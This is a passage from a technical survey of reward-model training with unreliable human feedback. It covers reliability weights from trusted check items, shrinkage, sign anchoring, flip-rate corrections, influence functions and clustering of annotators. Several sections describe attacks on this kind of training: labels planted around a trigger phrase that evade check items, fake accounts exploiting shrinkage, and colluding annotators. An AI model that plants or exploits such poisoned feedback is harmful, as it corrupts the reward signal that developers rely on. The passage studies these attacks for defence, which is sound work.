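Scores also depend on how hard the check items were. In the joint model, an annotator's log-odds of choosing the better output equal β_k times the reward gap. If every check item had a gap of 1, the weight of 0.76 would also be the annotator's β_k. If every gap were 3, the same score would mean a β_k of 0.25. Using only comparisons on which the trusted evaluators felt certain makes the test easy, so mediocre annotators look good. A random sample of the pool's ordinary comparisons avoids this problem.

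Check items are also harder for annotators to recognise when they are chosen at random. If annotators can tell which comparisons are checks, they can answer those carefully and rush the rest. An attacker who misbehaves only when a trigger phrase appears will pass even a well-hidden test unless some check items contain the phrase.

### Annotators with few check items

Annotators who have judged only a few check items can get extreme scores by chance. Someone who agrees with the trusted evaluator on three out of three has a raw accuracy of 100%, which would give them an infinite weight. The formula (s + 1)/(t + 2) instead estimates their accuracy at 4/5, which gives a weight of 1.39. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to everyone's record, pulling all estimates towards 50%.

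Pulling each annotator's estimated accuracy towards a common value is called shrinkage, and the pool's average accuracy is usually a better value to use than 50%. If annotators in the pool agree with the trusted evaluators 70% of the time on average, the developer can add seven imaginary successes and three imaginary failures to each annotator's record. An annotator with s successes on t check items then has an estimated accuracy of (s + 7)/(t + 10), and the imaginary items affect the estimate less as t grows.

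| Score on check items | Accuracy and weight, uniform prior | Accuracy and weight, shrunk towards a pool average of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 80%, 1.39 | 77%, 1.20 |
| 14 of 20 | 68%, 0.76 | 70%, 0.85 |
| 1 of 4 | 33%, −0.69 | 57%, 0.29 |
| 5 of 20 | 27%, −0.98 | 40%, −0.41 |
| 25 of 100 | 25%, −1.07 | 29%, −0.89 |

The choice between a uniform prior and shrinkage matters most for the annotator who got one of four check items right. With a uniform prior, the developer would start reversing this person's answers because of three disagreements, while shrinkage would keep a small positive weight on the answers until more evidence comes in. After 100 check items, the two methods give nearly the same estimate.

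The developer can estimate from the scores how strongly to pull each one toward the average. Suppose every annotator has judged 20 check items, and their scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points, which leaves about 14 points for real differences between people. For that spread, the right amount of shrinkage is equivalent to adding ten imaginary check items, scored at the average, to each annotator's record. If luck explained nearly all the variation in scores, the annotators would be about equally good, and the developer should pull everyone close to the average.

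*PEBS* (Raj) applies this approach to a different property of annotators, how they use a rating scale. Some people give everything high marks, and some use only the middle of the scale. The method estimates each rater's habits from some of their ratings, then shrinks those estimates towards the population average. On PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, it reduced the error in predicting a rater's other ratings by 8.58% compared with a standard population-wide correction. The result supports shrinkage for annotators with little data, but it does not test estimates of reliability.

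Attackers can exploit shrinkage towards a good average because it gives new accounts weight before they have judged any check items. A new annotator starts with a weight of zero under a uniform prior, but 0.85 if the pool average is 70%. Each of a hundred fake accounts would also start at 0.85. A developer who fears attacks can wait to apply the pool's average until an account has judged a minimum number of check items.

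### Building trusted judgements into the joint model

Weights based only on check items don't use the pool's other answers. An annotator may judge 20 check items and 2,000 ordinary comparisons, and a joint model can learn from all of them. Ibrahim and colleagues note that methods for combining crowd labels usually work without known answers, but that a limited number are sometimes available, which makes the problem semi-supervised.

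Dawid and Skene's algorithm normally re-estimates the true answer to every item in each round. To add an anchor, the developer enters the trusted answers for the check items and keeps them fixed. The algorithm then scores each annotator partly against these fixed answers and partly against its current estimates for the other items.

Bary and colleagues review two crowdsourcing systems that mix sources of known and unknown quality. In a method by Welinder and colleagues, the system collects image labels from both approved and unknown annotators until it is confident enough or reaches a cost limit. It then approves some unknown annotators based on the estimated quality of their labels. This lets the trusted group grow cheaply, but a wrongly approved annotator helps to decide whom to approve next. CLARA, which helps to flag content that breaks a platform's guidelines, combines human labels with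 the predictions of several machine-learning models. It needs a lot of training data with known answers.

With a reward model, the developer can fix the reliability of the trusted evaluators instead of the answers. The developer sets their β to 1 and estimates each pool annotator's β_k during training. The trusted comparisons enter the training loss through the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, under which trusted evaluators usually pick the better output but sometimes make mistakes on close pairs, so no single trusted judgement has to be correct.

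Fixing one β breaks the sign ambiguity. The reversed solution fits the data equally well only if everybody's reliability changes sign along with the reward, and the trusted evaluators' reliability can no longer change. It also removes the ambiguity of scale, because doubling the rewards would require halving the trusted evaluators' β. In the proof by Hosseini and colleagues, any two solutions that fit equally well differ only in this way:

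R′ = aR + b, and β′_k = β_k/a

Since the trusted β must be 1 in both solutions, a must be 1. Only the constant b is still undetermined, and it doesn't affect any comparison. The proof applies only if the trusted evaluators share comparisons with the pool, directly or through a chain of other annotators.

The fixed scale should also help with two-option questions, on which REALM underrated good annotators. Ghiasvand and colleagues report that REALM ranked annotators in the correct order in all fifteen combinations of five datasets and three annotator mixtures. Its unanchored estimates were therefore good for ranking annotators but poor at showing how reliable each one was, which a few check items measure.

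A developer who has already scored every annotator on check items could use those scores as starting values for β_k, which multiplies the reward gap, and let training refine them. The developer could instead enter them as fixed error rates, as in Crowd-BT. Hosseini and colleagues compared β_k with error rates, learning both from the pool's answers. They trained a simulated walking robot with two honest annotators, two random ones and one who answered in reverse. With β_k the robot reached a score of about 950. With error rates it levelled off around 850 and fell to about 700 near the end. This suggests using β_k, though the evidence is a single simulated task whose annotators followed the β_k formula.

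### How ten comparisons can settle the sign

Suppose training on the pool's answers has produced two candidates, a reward and its negative. A trusted evaluator compares two outputs whose rewards differ by 1. The evaluator picks the output that a candidate scores higher with probability 73% if that candidate has the right sign and 27% if it is reversed.

Each choice of the truly better output therefore multiplies the odds for the right sign by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each choice of the worse one divides them by the same number. The log-odds rise or fall by 1 nat, the unit for natural logarithms. The better output wins 73% of the time, so the average gain is 0.73 − 0.27, or 0.46 nats per comparison. Ten comparisons yield about 4.6 nats on average, equivalent to odds of about 100 to 1.

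By chance, the evaluator would pick the worse output in six or more of the ten comparisons about 3% of the time, and the evidence would then favour the wrong sign. The count would be tied another 7% of the time. Clear-cut pairs reduce this risk because a comparison with a reward gap of 2 supplies about 1.5 nats of evidence on average, compared with only 0.12 for a gap of 0.5.

The size of the pool does not affect this calculation, since its answers fit both candidates equally well. The ten trusted comparisons can settle the choice because the pool's answers have already narrowed the possibilities to two. If colluding annotators have shuffled their answers together, more candidates remain, and the trusted comparisons have to rule out each false one.

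### Why training can still end in the wrong place

Even when the odds favour one solution by 100 to 1, the training algorithm still has to find it. Reward models learn through many small adjustments, each of which improves the fit slightly. If most evaluators give reversed judgements and have already pulled the model towards the wrong solution, these adjustments may never bring it to the better one.

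Suppose the pool contains 10,000 comparisons between outputs with a reward gap of 1, all from annotators with a reliability of 1 or −1. If the model moved from one solution to the other by shrinking all its rewards to zero and growing them again in the opposite direction, it would give every answer a probability of 50% when the rewards reached zero. At that point, the fit to the pool's answers would be worse by about 0.11 nats per comparison, or 1,100 nats in total. Reaching the other solution would improve the fit to the ten trusted comparisons by about 4.6 nats in total. A flexible reward model can reduce its loss more easily by staying at the current solution and learning the ten comparisons as exceptions. Counting each trusted comparison a hundred times strengthens the pull towards the other solution but also makes such memorising more likely.

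It is safer to start from the trusted judgements. The developer first trains the reward model on the trusted set alone, with every pool annotator's β_k at zero, then adds the pool's answers. The first adjustment to β_k therefore depends on whether annotator k's answers match a reward model that has learned only from trusted evaluators. This early model can be rough and still help distinguish a reliable annotator from a guesser. Suppose it is right about 60% of an annotator's pairs, the annotator is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two would agree on about 560 of 1,000 comparisons, whereas a guesser would agree with the model on about 500, with a standard deviation of 16.

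Developers can also correct the sign after training, by multiplying all the reward model's scores by −1 if it contradicts the trusted evaluators on most of their comparisons. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if the whole reward is reversed. If the model ranks answers about recipes correctly and answers about citations backwards, the change would correct its rankings on citations but reverse them on recipes.

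The repair also has to come early when training is interactive, with annotators judging new behaviours as the system learns. A reversed reward changes what the system does, and therefore which behaviours annotators see next. Checking the sign after the first few hundred comparisons keeps annotators from using the remaining comparisons on behaviours that nobody wants.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest external anchors for future work. An obvious test for a method that begins with trusted comparisons would be the case where most evaluators give reversed judgements, since their method failed there when it started from zero.

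### Annotators who share no comparison with a trusted evaluator

In a large project, many pool annotators will never see a check item, but the developer can still score them indirectly in two ways.

An annotator who has not judged any check items can be scored through one who has. Suppose that Ben has judged check items and Caro has not. Ben's score shows that he is right 80% of the time, so his x, which is twice his accuracy minus 1, is 0.6. Ben and Caro agree on 56% of the comparisons they share, which means that the product of their x values is 0.12. Caro's x must therefore be 0.2, and her accuracy 60%. An error in Ben's estimated accuracy causes an error in the opposite direction in Caro's. If bad luck on the check items had put Ben at 68%, the same 56% agreement would have put Caro at about two-thirds.

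The shared reward model can take the place of the chain when annotators have no comparisons in common. If a trusted evaluator prefers accurate summaries to inaccurate ones in several comparisons, the reward model learns to score accuracy highly. It then predicts which is better of two other summaries that only Dan has compared. If Dan usually agrees with such predictions, his β_k rises. Hosseini and colleagues relied on this effect in their robot experiments, although their proof does not guarantee it.

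The reward model's mistakes then distort the estimate of Dan's reliability. If he is right 90% of the time and the reward model is right about 80% of his pairs, they will agree on 74%, and Dan will look like a mediocre annotator. On a topic where the reward model is right only 40% of the time, they will agree on 42%, and the method will begin to treat Dan as someone who usually picks the worse response. An annotator who shares the model's mistakes, such as a preference for long answers, will look more reliable than Dan.

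Even a few check items per annotator would expose the worst of these errors. If Dan does well on check items but often disagrees with the reward model, the developer should suspect the reward model first.

### Reliability that varies by topic

Dan's case shows why one reliability score per annotator may not be enough, since people know different things. An early paper, *Modeling Annotator Expertise* (2010), estimates true labels together with each annotator's expertise, which varies by item. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes later methods that estimate each annotator's expertise separately for each topic. Some also account for annotators improving as they work. When annotators improve, old scores go out of date and the developer has to keep adding check items.

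Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They replace the fixed β_k with a function of the two behaviours that the annotator compares:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k(A, B) × (R(A) − R(B)))

The same person can then have a high β for one pair and a β near zero for another. Hosseini and colleagues aimed to decide which annotator should judge which comparison. They report that they specified the β functions themselves in their experiments and left estimating them from people's answers as a separate problem.

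Check items can supply the estimates, but dividing them by topic leaves few for each. Suppose Eva agrees with the trusted evaluators on 15 of 16 general check items and on none of 4 about answers with citations. Her overall score of 15 out of 20 gives her a weight of 0.98 on every topic, which is too high for citations. The four citation items alone give a weight of −1.61, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from so few items.

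As a compromise, the developer can shrink each of Eva's topic scores towards her overall accuracy of 75%, again counting that overall figure as ten check items. Her weight on citations becomes 0.14, so her judgements there have almost no effect on the reward model. Her weight on everything else rises to 1.86.

The result changes if most of the pool makes the same mistake. Suppose that annotators agree with the trusted evaluators on only 30% of the citation items on average, because few of them click the links. It then makes more sense to pull Eva's citation score towards 30%, which gives her a weight of −1.30, so the reward model would learn from her answers in reverse. Before reversing her answers, the developer needs more citation items, since the four existing ones may have something else in common. Having more people answer the same four items would not rule that out.

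### Choosing among trained reward models

The developer can also keep the trusted set out of training and use it to test finished reward models. They train several models, with different settings or different random starts, and keep the one that agrees most often with the trusted evaluators.

Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*, combined this design with a reliability β_i(s) for each annotator i that varies with the situation s. As Hosseini and colleagues describe the method, it learns a reward model and the annotators' reliabilities together from existing comparisons. The setting is a contextual bandit, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which each situation calls for a single decision. The method uses a subset of trusted comparisons to choose which checkpoint, or version of the model saved during training,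 to keep.

In their main experiments, Czempin and colleagues assumed that nobody answers in reverse, and they did not let β_i(s) fall below zero. If most evaluators did answer in reverse, training would therefore tend to learn the reversed reward. The trusted subset could reveal the failure, since every checkpoint would score badly, but it could not supply a good checkpoint.

Selection therefore works only if at least one candidate is good, and candidates varied widely in the results of Hosseini and colleagues. With one honest annotator and three reversed, every zero start failed, so choosing among them would achieve nothing. But large random starts succeeded 62.5% of the time, so a developer who trained five reward models from them would have a 99% chance of getting at least one with the right sign, and could use a few trusted comparisons to pick it out. Random starts therefore give a developer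 with a trusted validation set a useful range of candidates, though they are a risk for one who trains a single model without an anchor. With three honest annotators and one random, only 18% of random starts succeeded, so five attempts would include a correct one just 63% of the time.

A trusted validation set is better at catching large failures than at ranking good models. On 100 comparisons, a reward model that is right 70% of the time will score 70%, give or take about 5 points. This is easily enough to distinguish it from a model with the opposite preferences, which is right 30% of the time, but not from one that is right 72% of the time. Mild corruption would also go unnoticed. Wu measured a 0.9-point fall in accuracy after swapping 10% of the labels, which is far too small to detect with a few hundred trusted comparisons.

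The winner's score will also be too high, because the best of twenty candidates wins partly by luck. The same problem arises if the developer uses one set of trusted comparisons both to weight the annotators and to choose the reward model, since the training will already have fitted those judgements. The developer therefore needs separate trusted comparisons for weighting the annotators, choosing the reward model and running a final test.

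## What can be done when the feedback does not say who gave it?

Weighting annotators by their reliability requires a record of who gave each answer, and many public preference datasets don't include one. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets Huang and colleagues used, has no annotator identifiers. A developer starting a new project can avoid the problem by giving each annotator a random number and storing it with every answer. Identifiers usually can't be added to an existing dataset, so the developer has to assess the label on each comparison individually.

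Measures of consistency have the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues propose scoring annotators by how consistently they answer when a question is repeated later, in different words or in a different order. This score is useful only if the developer knows which answers came from the same person.

The developer can still use a trusted set to estimate how often the pool's labels are wrong, find the comparisons that do harm, or train a model that relabels the pool's comparisons.

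### Correcting for a known flip rate

The simplest assumption is that every label in the pool has the same chance ρ, the flip rate, of being the opposite of what a good annotator would have answered. If good annotators prefer A to B with probability p, the share of pool labels that favour A is

q = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ)

Suppose that 58% of the labels favour A and the flip rate is 30%. The true preference is then (0.58 − 0.30)/0.40, or 70%. The answer depends heavily on the flip rate:

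| Assumed flip rate | True preference implied by an observed 58% | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 35% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 40% | 90% | 2.20 |

If the true flip rate is 35% rather than 30%, the preference is 77% and the reward gap is 40% larger. At 42% the formula gives a preference of 100%, and at 50% the labels carry no information. An estimate of the flip rate from 100 trusted judgements is typically off by about 5 points, so the developer could easily mistake one row of the table for the next. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 labels, the observed 58% has a standard error of about 5 points, which becomes about 12 points after dividing by 0.40.

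Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so in practice the correction goes into the training loss. If Δ is the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's score, the corrected loss is

−log[(1 − ρ)σ(Δ) + ρσ(−Δ)]

This mostly changes how the reward model responds to surprising labels. Suppose the model already scores the chosen output 3 points below the rejected one. The ordinary loss pushes the scores towards the label with a force of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. With a flip rate of 30%, the corrected loss reduces that force to 0.06, because a label this surprising has about a 10% chance of being right.

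*RE-PO* (2025) weights each label by this kind of probability, but it estimates the error rates from the labels themselves, without a trusted set.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, showed how to estimate the error rates from trusted labels. They first trained a classifier on the untrusted labels to predict what the untrusted source would answer. They then ran it on the trusted examples, which therefore didn't need labels from the untrusted source. The average probability it gave to "negative" on truly positive examples was their estimate of how often the source mislabelled positive examples. Finally, they trained a new classifier, using the corrected loss on untrusted labels and the ordinary loss on trusted ones.

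In one test, Hendrycks and colleagues used IMDB film reviews, each either positive or negative. They treated 5% of the reviews as trusted and reversed between none and all of the other labels. On average across these levels of corruption, the corrected classifier was wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 37% for a classifier trained only on the trusted reviews and 49% for one trained on all the reviews without correction. An earlier correction method that estimated error rates without trusted labels was also wrong 49% of the time, as expected from the sign ambiguity.

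### When the flip rate is not uniform

Hendrycks and colleagues reversed labels at random, so their data fitted the assumption behind the correction, but real errors fit it less well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*) traced most disagreements between annotators to causes such as unclear tasks and differences over style, and argued against treating disagreement as simple noise. Xu, Ye and colleagues (*When Human Preferences Flip*) let the chance that a label is reversed vary from one comparison to the next.

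A uniform correction can make a shared bias worse. Suppose the pool prefers long outputs. It flips 10% of labels when the longer output is better and 50% when the shorter one is, so the average flip rate is 30%. Take two pairs in which good annotators would choose the better output 70% of the time. If the better output is the longer one, it gets 66% of the pool's labels, which the correction raises to 90%. If it is the shorter one, it gets 50%, which the correction leaves unchanged. The true reward gap is 0.85 in both pairs, but the corrected gaps are 2.20 and 0. Without the correction they would have been 0.66 and 0, so the correction more than triples the advantage of length.

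The method of Hendrycks and colleagues can handle this example because it estimates a separate error rate for each true label. The developer would record every answer as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B, then estimate how often the pool gets each label wrong. This works only for a bias the developer already suspects.

Disagreements with trusted evaluators can overstate the flip rate, because even faultless annotators disagree on close pairs, 39% of the time when the reward gap is 1. At that gap, they prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time. A developer who took 39% for the flip rate would "correct" that 73% to an impossible 155%, and training would keep pushing the two scores further apart. Measuring the rate on clear-cut pairs, where careful people rarely differ, is safer, although it misses mistakes that the pool makes only on hard pairs.

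### Weighting each comparison by its effect on the trusted set

The developer can also skip the error model and look at what each comparison does to the reward model. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every pool comparison i a weight w_i, and search for the weights that lead to the lowest loss on a small trusted set:

choose w to minimise L_trusted(θ(w)), where θ(w) is the model trained on Σ w_i ℓ_i

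Here ℓ_i is the ordinary training loss on comparison i. A single training step shows where the weights come from. With a step of size η, each unit of extra weight on comparison i changes the trusted loss by about

−η (g_trusted · g_i)

The gradient g_i shows how the loss on comparison i changes with each model parameter, and g_trusted does the same for the trusted set. If learning from comparison i also improves the model's predictions of the trusted judgements, the product is positive and the weight goes up. If it makes those predictions worse, the weight goes down until it reaches zero. Because the weight cannot become negative, the method can only discard a reversed label, whereas a negative β_k would flip it back.

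Weights can have the same effect as a flip correction. In the earlier example, counting each answer for A 1.69 times as heavily as each answer for B turns the observed 58% into 70%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, weights from a similar two-level optimisation exactly cancel the distortion from wrong labels.

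Looking only one training step ahead takes little computation but ignores the weights' later effects. Driss and colleagues traced these effects through longer stretches of training, typically 5–10% of a run, and repeated the run several times. Their results became much worse when they cut the stretches to little more than a single step.

They trained on 155,577 votes from Arena, a platform where users compare chatbots' answers. The trusted set held 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and programming, which qualified people had judged or which had a known correct answer. Without weights, the reward model's loss on other comparisons of this kind was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 that guessing would give. With weights, it fell to 0.557. Much of the gain probably came from favouring relevant votes rather than reliable ones, because the weights can favour votes on technical questions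 even if the other votes are sound.

In a more direct test of reliability, Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, and used 3,000 votes on expert-level prompts as the target. The optimisation did not use the flags, but it gradually reduced the weight of the flagged votes, and the weighting undid the damage in almost all mixtures. The target votes were also filtered from Arena's data, so they may share biases with the ordinary votes.

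Overfitting was a recurring problem. When 155,577 separate weights were fitted to 3,000 target comparisons, the first few updates lowered the loss on held-out comparisons, but later ones raised it. Driss and colleagues used 100 further comparisons to decide when to stop. They also tried predicting each weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and the two answers, which needs only 4,609 parameters. This did about as well as separate weights on the technical target. The rule also worked for votes it had not been fitted on, and weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters.

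A developer could instead train on the trusted comparisons directly. In an experiment with 33,000 Arena votes, Driss and colleagues got the best results by doing both. At every budget they tried, using 250 technical comparisons to determine the weights and training on the rest gave a lower held-out loss than training on all of them. To help explain this, they prove that in a simplified regression problem, a trusted set far too small to learn from can still identify a clean part of a large pool, whereas fine-tuning on the same set leaves some of the pool's bias in place. The proof assumes a perfect search through all possible subsets, which is infeasible for real datasets.

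The weights depend on which topics the trusted set covers. If all the trusted comparisons concern science, a sound judgement about two recipes does little to reduce the trusted loss and may lose its weight. Labels planted around a trigger phrase keep their weight unless the trusted set contains the phrase, just as check items fail to catch them.

### Finding harmful comparisons after training

Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate how a finished model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The influence of comparison i on the trusted loss is

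I_i = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ g_i

The gradients have the same meaning as before. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits changes to the model. A positive I_i means that giving the comparison more weight would raise the trusted loss. Removing that comparison from a dataset of n comparisons should lower the trusted loss by about I_i/n.

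Calculating H exactly is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. A developer can therefore test the same dataset against several trusted sets in little extra time.

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can be used to find biased labels. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons and reversed 6.56% of the labels in favour of longer answers. In a second dataset, they reversed 4.17% in favour of sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. A reversed comparison had a higher influence score than an unreversed one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Other statistical detectors reached about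 60%.

The researchers then applied the method to the original labels and had people inspect the 100 comparisons scored as most harmful and 100 chosen at random.

| Verdict on the label | 100 most harmful scores | 100 random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Correct | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The flagged comparisons contained more than three times as many wrong labels. But automatically reversing all of them would correct 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong. The scores are more useful for choosing which comparisons a trusted evaluator should recheck.

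These results depended on a trusted set designed for the purpose. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the better answer was also short, and as few as 50 were enough. When they took the trusted comparisons from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the success rate fell from 80% to 62%. Like the two-rate flip correction, the method works best when the developer already knows which bias to look for.

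Deleting comparisons in bulk is riskier than inspecting them. Driss and colleagues compared their weights with several ways of selecting data by estimated influence. Keeping the 90% of Arena votes that scored best under influence functions gave a loss of 0.627 on technical comparisons. Keeping only 10% raised the loss to 1.764, far worse than guessing. Users had preferred the shorter answer in 57% of the remaining votes, compared with 40% in the full dataset. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to rely on length, though they did not test this directly. The best selection method reached a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for their weights in the same test.

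Influence scores can also help improve the instructions for future labelling. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who judged 432 pairs and a non-expert who judged 8,218. The non-expert had different priorities, such as caring more about length and less about correctness. Adjusting these priorities according to the influence scores increased agreement with the expert by 15.8%. Both labellers were formulas applied to the same ratings, so the experiment did not test how real annotators would respond. If the feedback does not identify who gave it, a developer could not advise individual labellers but could revise the guidelines for everyone.

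### Discarding the labels and keeping the comparisons

If the pool's labels are bad enough, the developer can discard them and keep only the pairs of outputs. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on a small labelled set, then uses it to label the remaining pairs. It keeps the labels to which the model assigns a probability of at least 80%, retrains the model on these and the original labels, and repeats the process.

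In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a probability of 80% corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, so the threshold leaves out pairs whose scores are closer than that. Some filter is necessary because a model that trains on all its own predictions only learns to repeat them.

He and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,750 labelled comparisons, one-sixteenth of their data. It scored 68.8% on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. After three rounds of self-labelling it scored 84.2%, close to the 86.2% it reached when trained on all the original labels. The starting labels came from ordinary preference datasets, not from trusted evaluators, and 43,750 is far more than a few experts could supply. The experiment shows that a good first model can replace most of the labels, but it does not test whether a small trusted set can produce such a model.

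Results with a weaker model were more mixed. Gemma, with 2 billion parameters and 175,000 labels, improved from 52.4% to 62.5% overall. But on the benchmark's harder chat questions, the first round of ordinary training lowered its accuracy from 50% to 36%, and self-labelling did not raise it. Training on every original label gave only 37.5%. He and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the easier chat questions, which reward long answers, and the harder ones, which reward short answers. The Llama model began at 41% on the harder questions but reached 59%.

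A reward model that starts out poor can therefore sometimes recover, but the confidence threshold does not filter out errors the model makes with high confidence. If it has learned to prefer long answers, it will confidently label the longer answer as better in many pairs and then train on those labels. The developer should keep some trusted comparisons out of training and use them to check how often the model's confident labels are right on each topic.

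Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found that even a very small model can do the labelling. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on part of Anthropic's dataset, had it relabel the rest, and used the new labels to train larger language models. A separate reward model scored these slightly higher than models trained on the human labels, for example 6.91 against 6.69 at 13 billion parameters. When GPT-4 compared the two versions, each won about equally often.

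The small model was uncertain about close pairs. When it disagreed with the human label, its choice was better in nearly half of the cases, so neither source was clearly more reliable on those pairs. The model was also trained on labels from the same crowd whose labels it replaced. Such training can average out random mistakes, but it passes on shared ones, such as a preference for answers with broken web links. Training the model on trusted evaluators' judgements instead would replace the crowd's biases in the new labels with those of the trusted evaluators.

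A model trained elsewhere can also supply the labels, with the trusted set used to weight them. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash relabel Arena comparisons, and it matched the users' votes 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human votes without weights did not improve on the human votes alone, but the weighted mixture gave the best reward model. Discarding every human label may therefore waste information that weighting could recover, as well as the money spent collecting the labels.

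### Predicting reliability from the task

When the developer does not know who answered a question, reliability-aware preference learning uses what the developer knows about the question instead. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, changes the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's answer is likely to match their true preferences, given limits such as a lack of knowledge or time. One way to do this is to use Daniels-Koch and Freedman's varying reliability, but with a single β(A, B) for the whole pool instead of one for each annotator. This β might be high for two short recipes and low for two long proofs. In a test where annotators were likely to make mistakes, the paper's adjusted models rewarded factual accuracy more than existing methods did.

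A trusted set can be used to estimate the values of β. Suppose the pool agrees with trusted evaluators on 80% of comparisons between short answers and 55% of comparisons between long technical answers, and that the typical reward gap is the same in both groups. The log-odds of agreement are 1.39 and 0.20, so β should be about seven times as high for the short answers. If agreement fell below 50% on some kind of question, β would be negative for that kind.

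This avoids the main weakness of a uniform flip rate and requires far fewer estimates than a separate weight for every comparison. The developer can also check the reason for each weight. But the developer has to choose the features, and any bias they don't capture will remain. Two labels on equally technical questions get the same β even if one came from a specialist and the other from someone clicking at random. If the dataset records how long each answer took, those times can help tell the two labels apart.

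## How can trusted and unknown evaluators be clustered?

When a dataset records who gave each answer, the developer can group annotators who judge alike into clusters, then find out which cluster the trusted evaluators agree with. Testing clusters takes much less work than testing individual annotators. Giving 1,000 annotators 20 check items each uses 20,000 answers and still leaves each person's score uncertain by about 10 percentage points. If those annotators fall into five clusters, a few dozen trusted judgements can test all five at once.

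### Checking clusters afterwards or seeding them

The developer can first run an algorithm that groups the pool annotators using only their own answers, then compare each cluster's preferences with the trusted set. Suppose two clusters prefer different outputs in one comparison out of five. Only those comparisons help to choose between the clusters, so 50 random trusted judgements include about ten useful ones. If the better output's reward is higher by 1 in each of the ten, they favour the right cluster by about 100 to 1 on average, as in the choice between a reward and its negative.

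Alternatively, the developer can use the trusted evaluators as seeds. The algorithm starts one cluster from them and adds the pool annotators whose answers fit it best. Seeds help when the main differences between annotators have little to do with reliability. If annotators differ most in how much they like bullet points, an algorithm without seeds may put those who like them in one cluster and those who don't in another, with careful and careless annotators in both. Neither cluster will then match the trusted evaluators well.

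Three trusted evaluators among 1,000 annotators barely influence an ordinary clustering algorithm, so the developer has to seed it by putting them in the same cluster or giving their answers extra weight. The judgements used for seeding can't also test the resulting cluster, so the developer needs other trusted judgements for that. If nobody in the pool judges as the trusted evaluators do, a seeded algorithm may still fill the trusted cluster with whoever comes closest. Clustering without seeds and then comparing each cluster with the trusted judgements will show that they all fit badly.

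Trusted answers can also be used only to tune the clustering. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, Teh and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier method by Kajino and colleagues, who used items with known answers to choose a constant that controls how strongly the algorithm groups annotators together.

### Two annotators rarely judge the same comparison

Clustering annotators by how often each pair agrees is difficult in a large project because most pairs have judged no comparisons in common. If two people each judge 100 comparisons chosen at random from 50,000, they share 100 × 100/50,000, or 0.2, on average, and about 82% of such pairs share none. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of comparisons, and it takes about 30 shared comparisons to distinguish them from two people who guess. To share that many, each would have to judge about 1,200 comparisons.

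The whole pool contains much more information than any one pair of annotators. A thousand annotators form about 500,000 pairs, which share about 100,000 comparisons in total. Ana and Dan may share no comparisons, but each shares some with other annotators, who in turn share some with one another. An algorithm can use these chains of overlap if it assumes that annotators follow only a few patterns.

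### Finding the honest cluster in sparse ratings

Steinhardt and colleagues designed their 2016 algorithm for this sparse case. Their raters give each item a rating from 0 to 1 instead of comparing two outputs, and the goal is to find the best fraction q of the items, such as the best 10%. Honest raters, who make up a fraction α of the pool, roughly agree on the ranking and therefore form one large cluster. Since at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, a few trusted ratings can then select the right one. (Learning a short list of candidates that includes a correct one is known as list-decodable learning.)

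The algorithm randomly assigns each of n raters about k of the m items, and never more than 2k. After they have all finished, a trusted evaluator, called the manager, rates about k₀ random items. This order prevents dishonest raters from adapting to the manager's ratings. The proof requires two such sets of ratings, though Steinhardt and colleagues say one is enough in practice.

Next, the algorithm estimates which items each rater would have put in the top fraction q after rating everything. It fills in a table M with a row for each rater and a column for each item, where M_ij is close to 1 if item j belongs among rater i's best. The algorithm looks for the table that maximises

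Σ A_ij M_ij

where A_ij is the rating that rater i gave to item j, or zero if there is none. The table must also meet three conditions:

0 ≤ M_ij ≤ 1

Σ_j M_ij ≤ qm for every rater i

‖M‖_* ≤ (2/(αε)) × √(αqnm)

Here ε is the loss in quality that the developer will tolerate.

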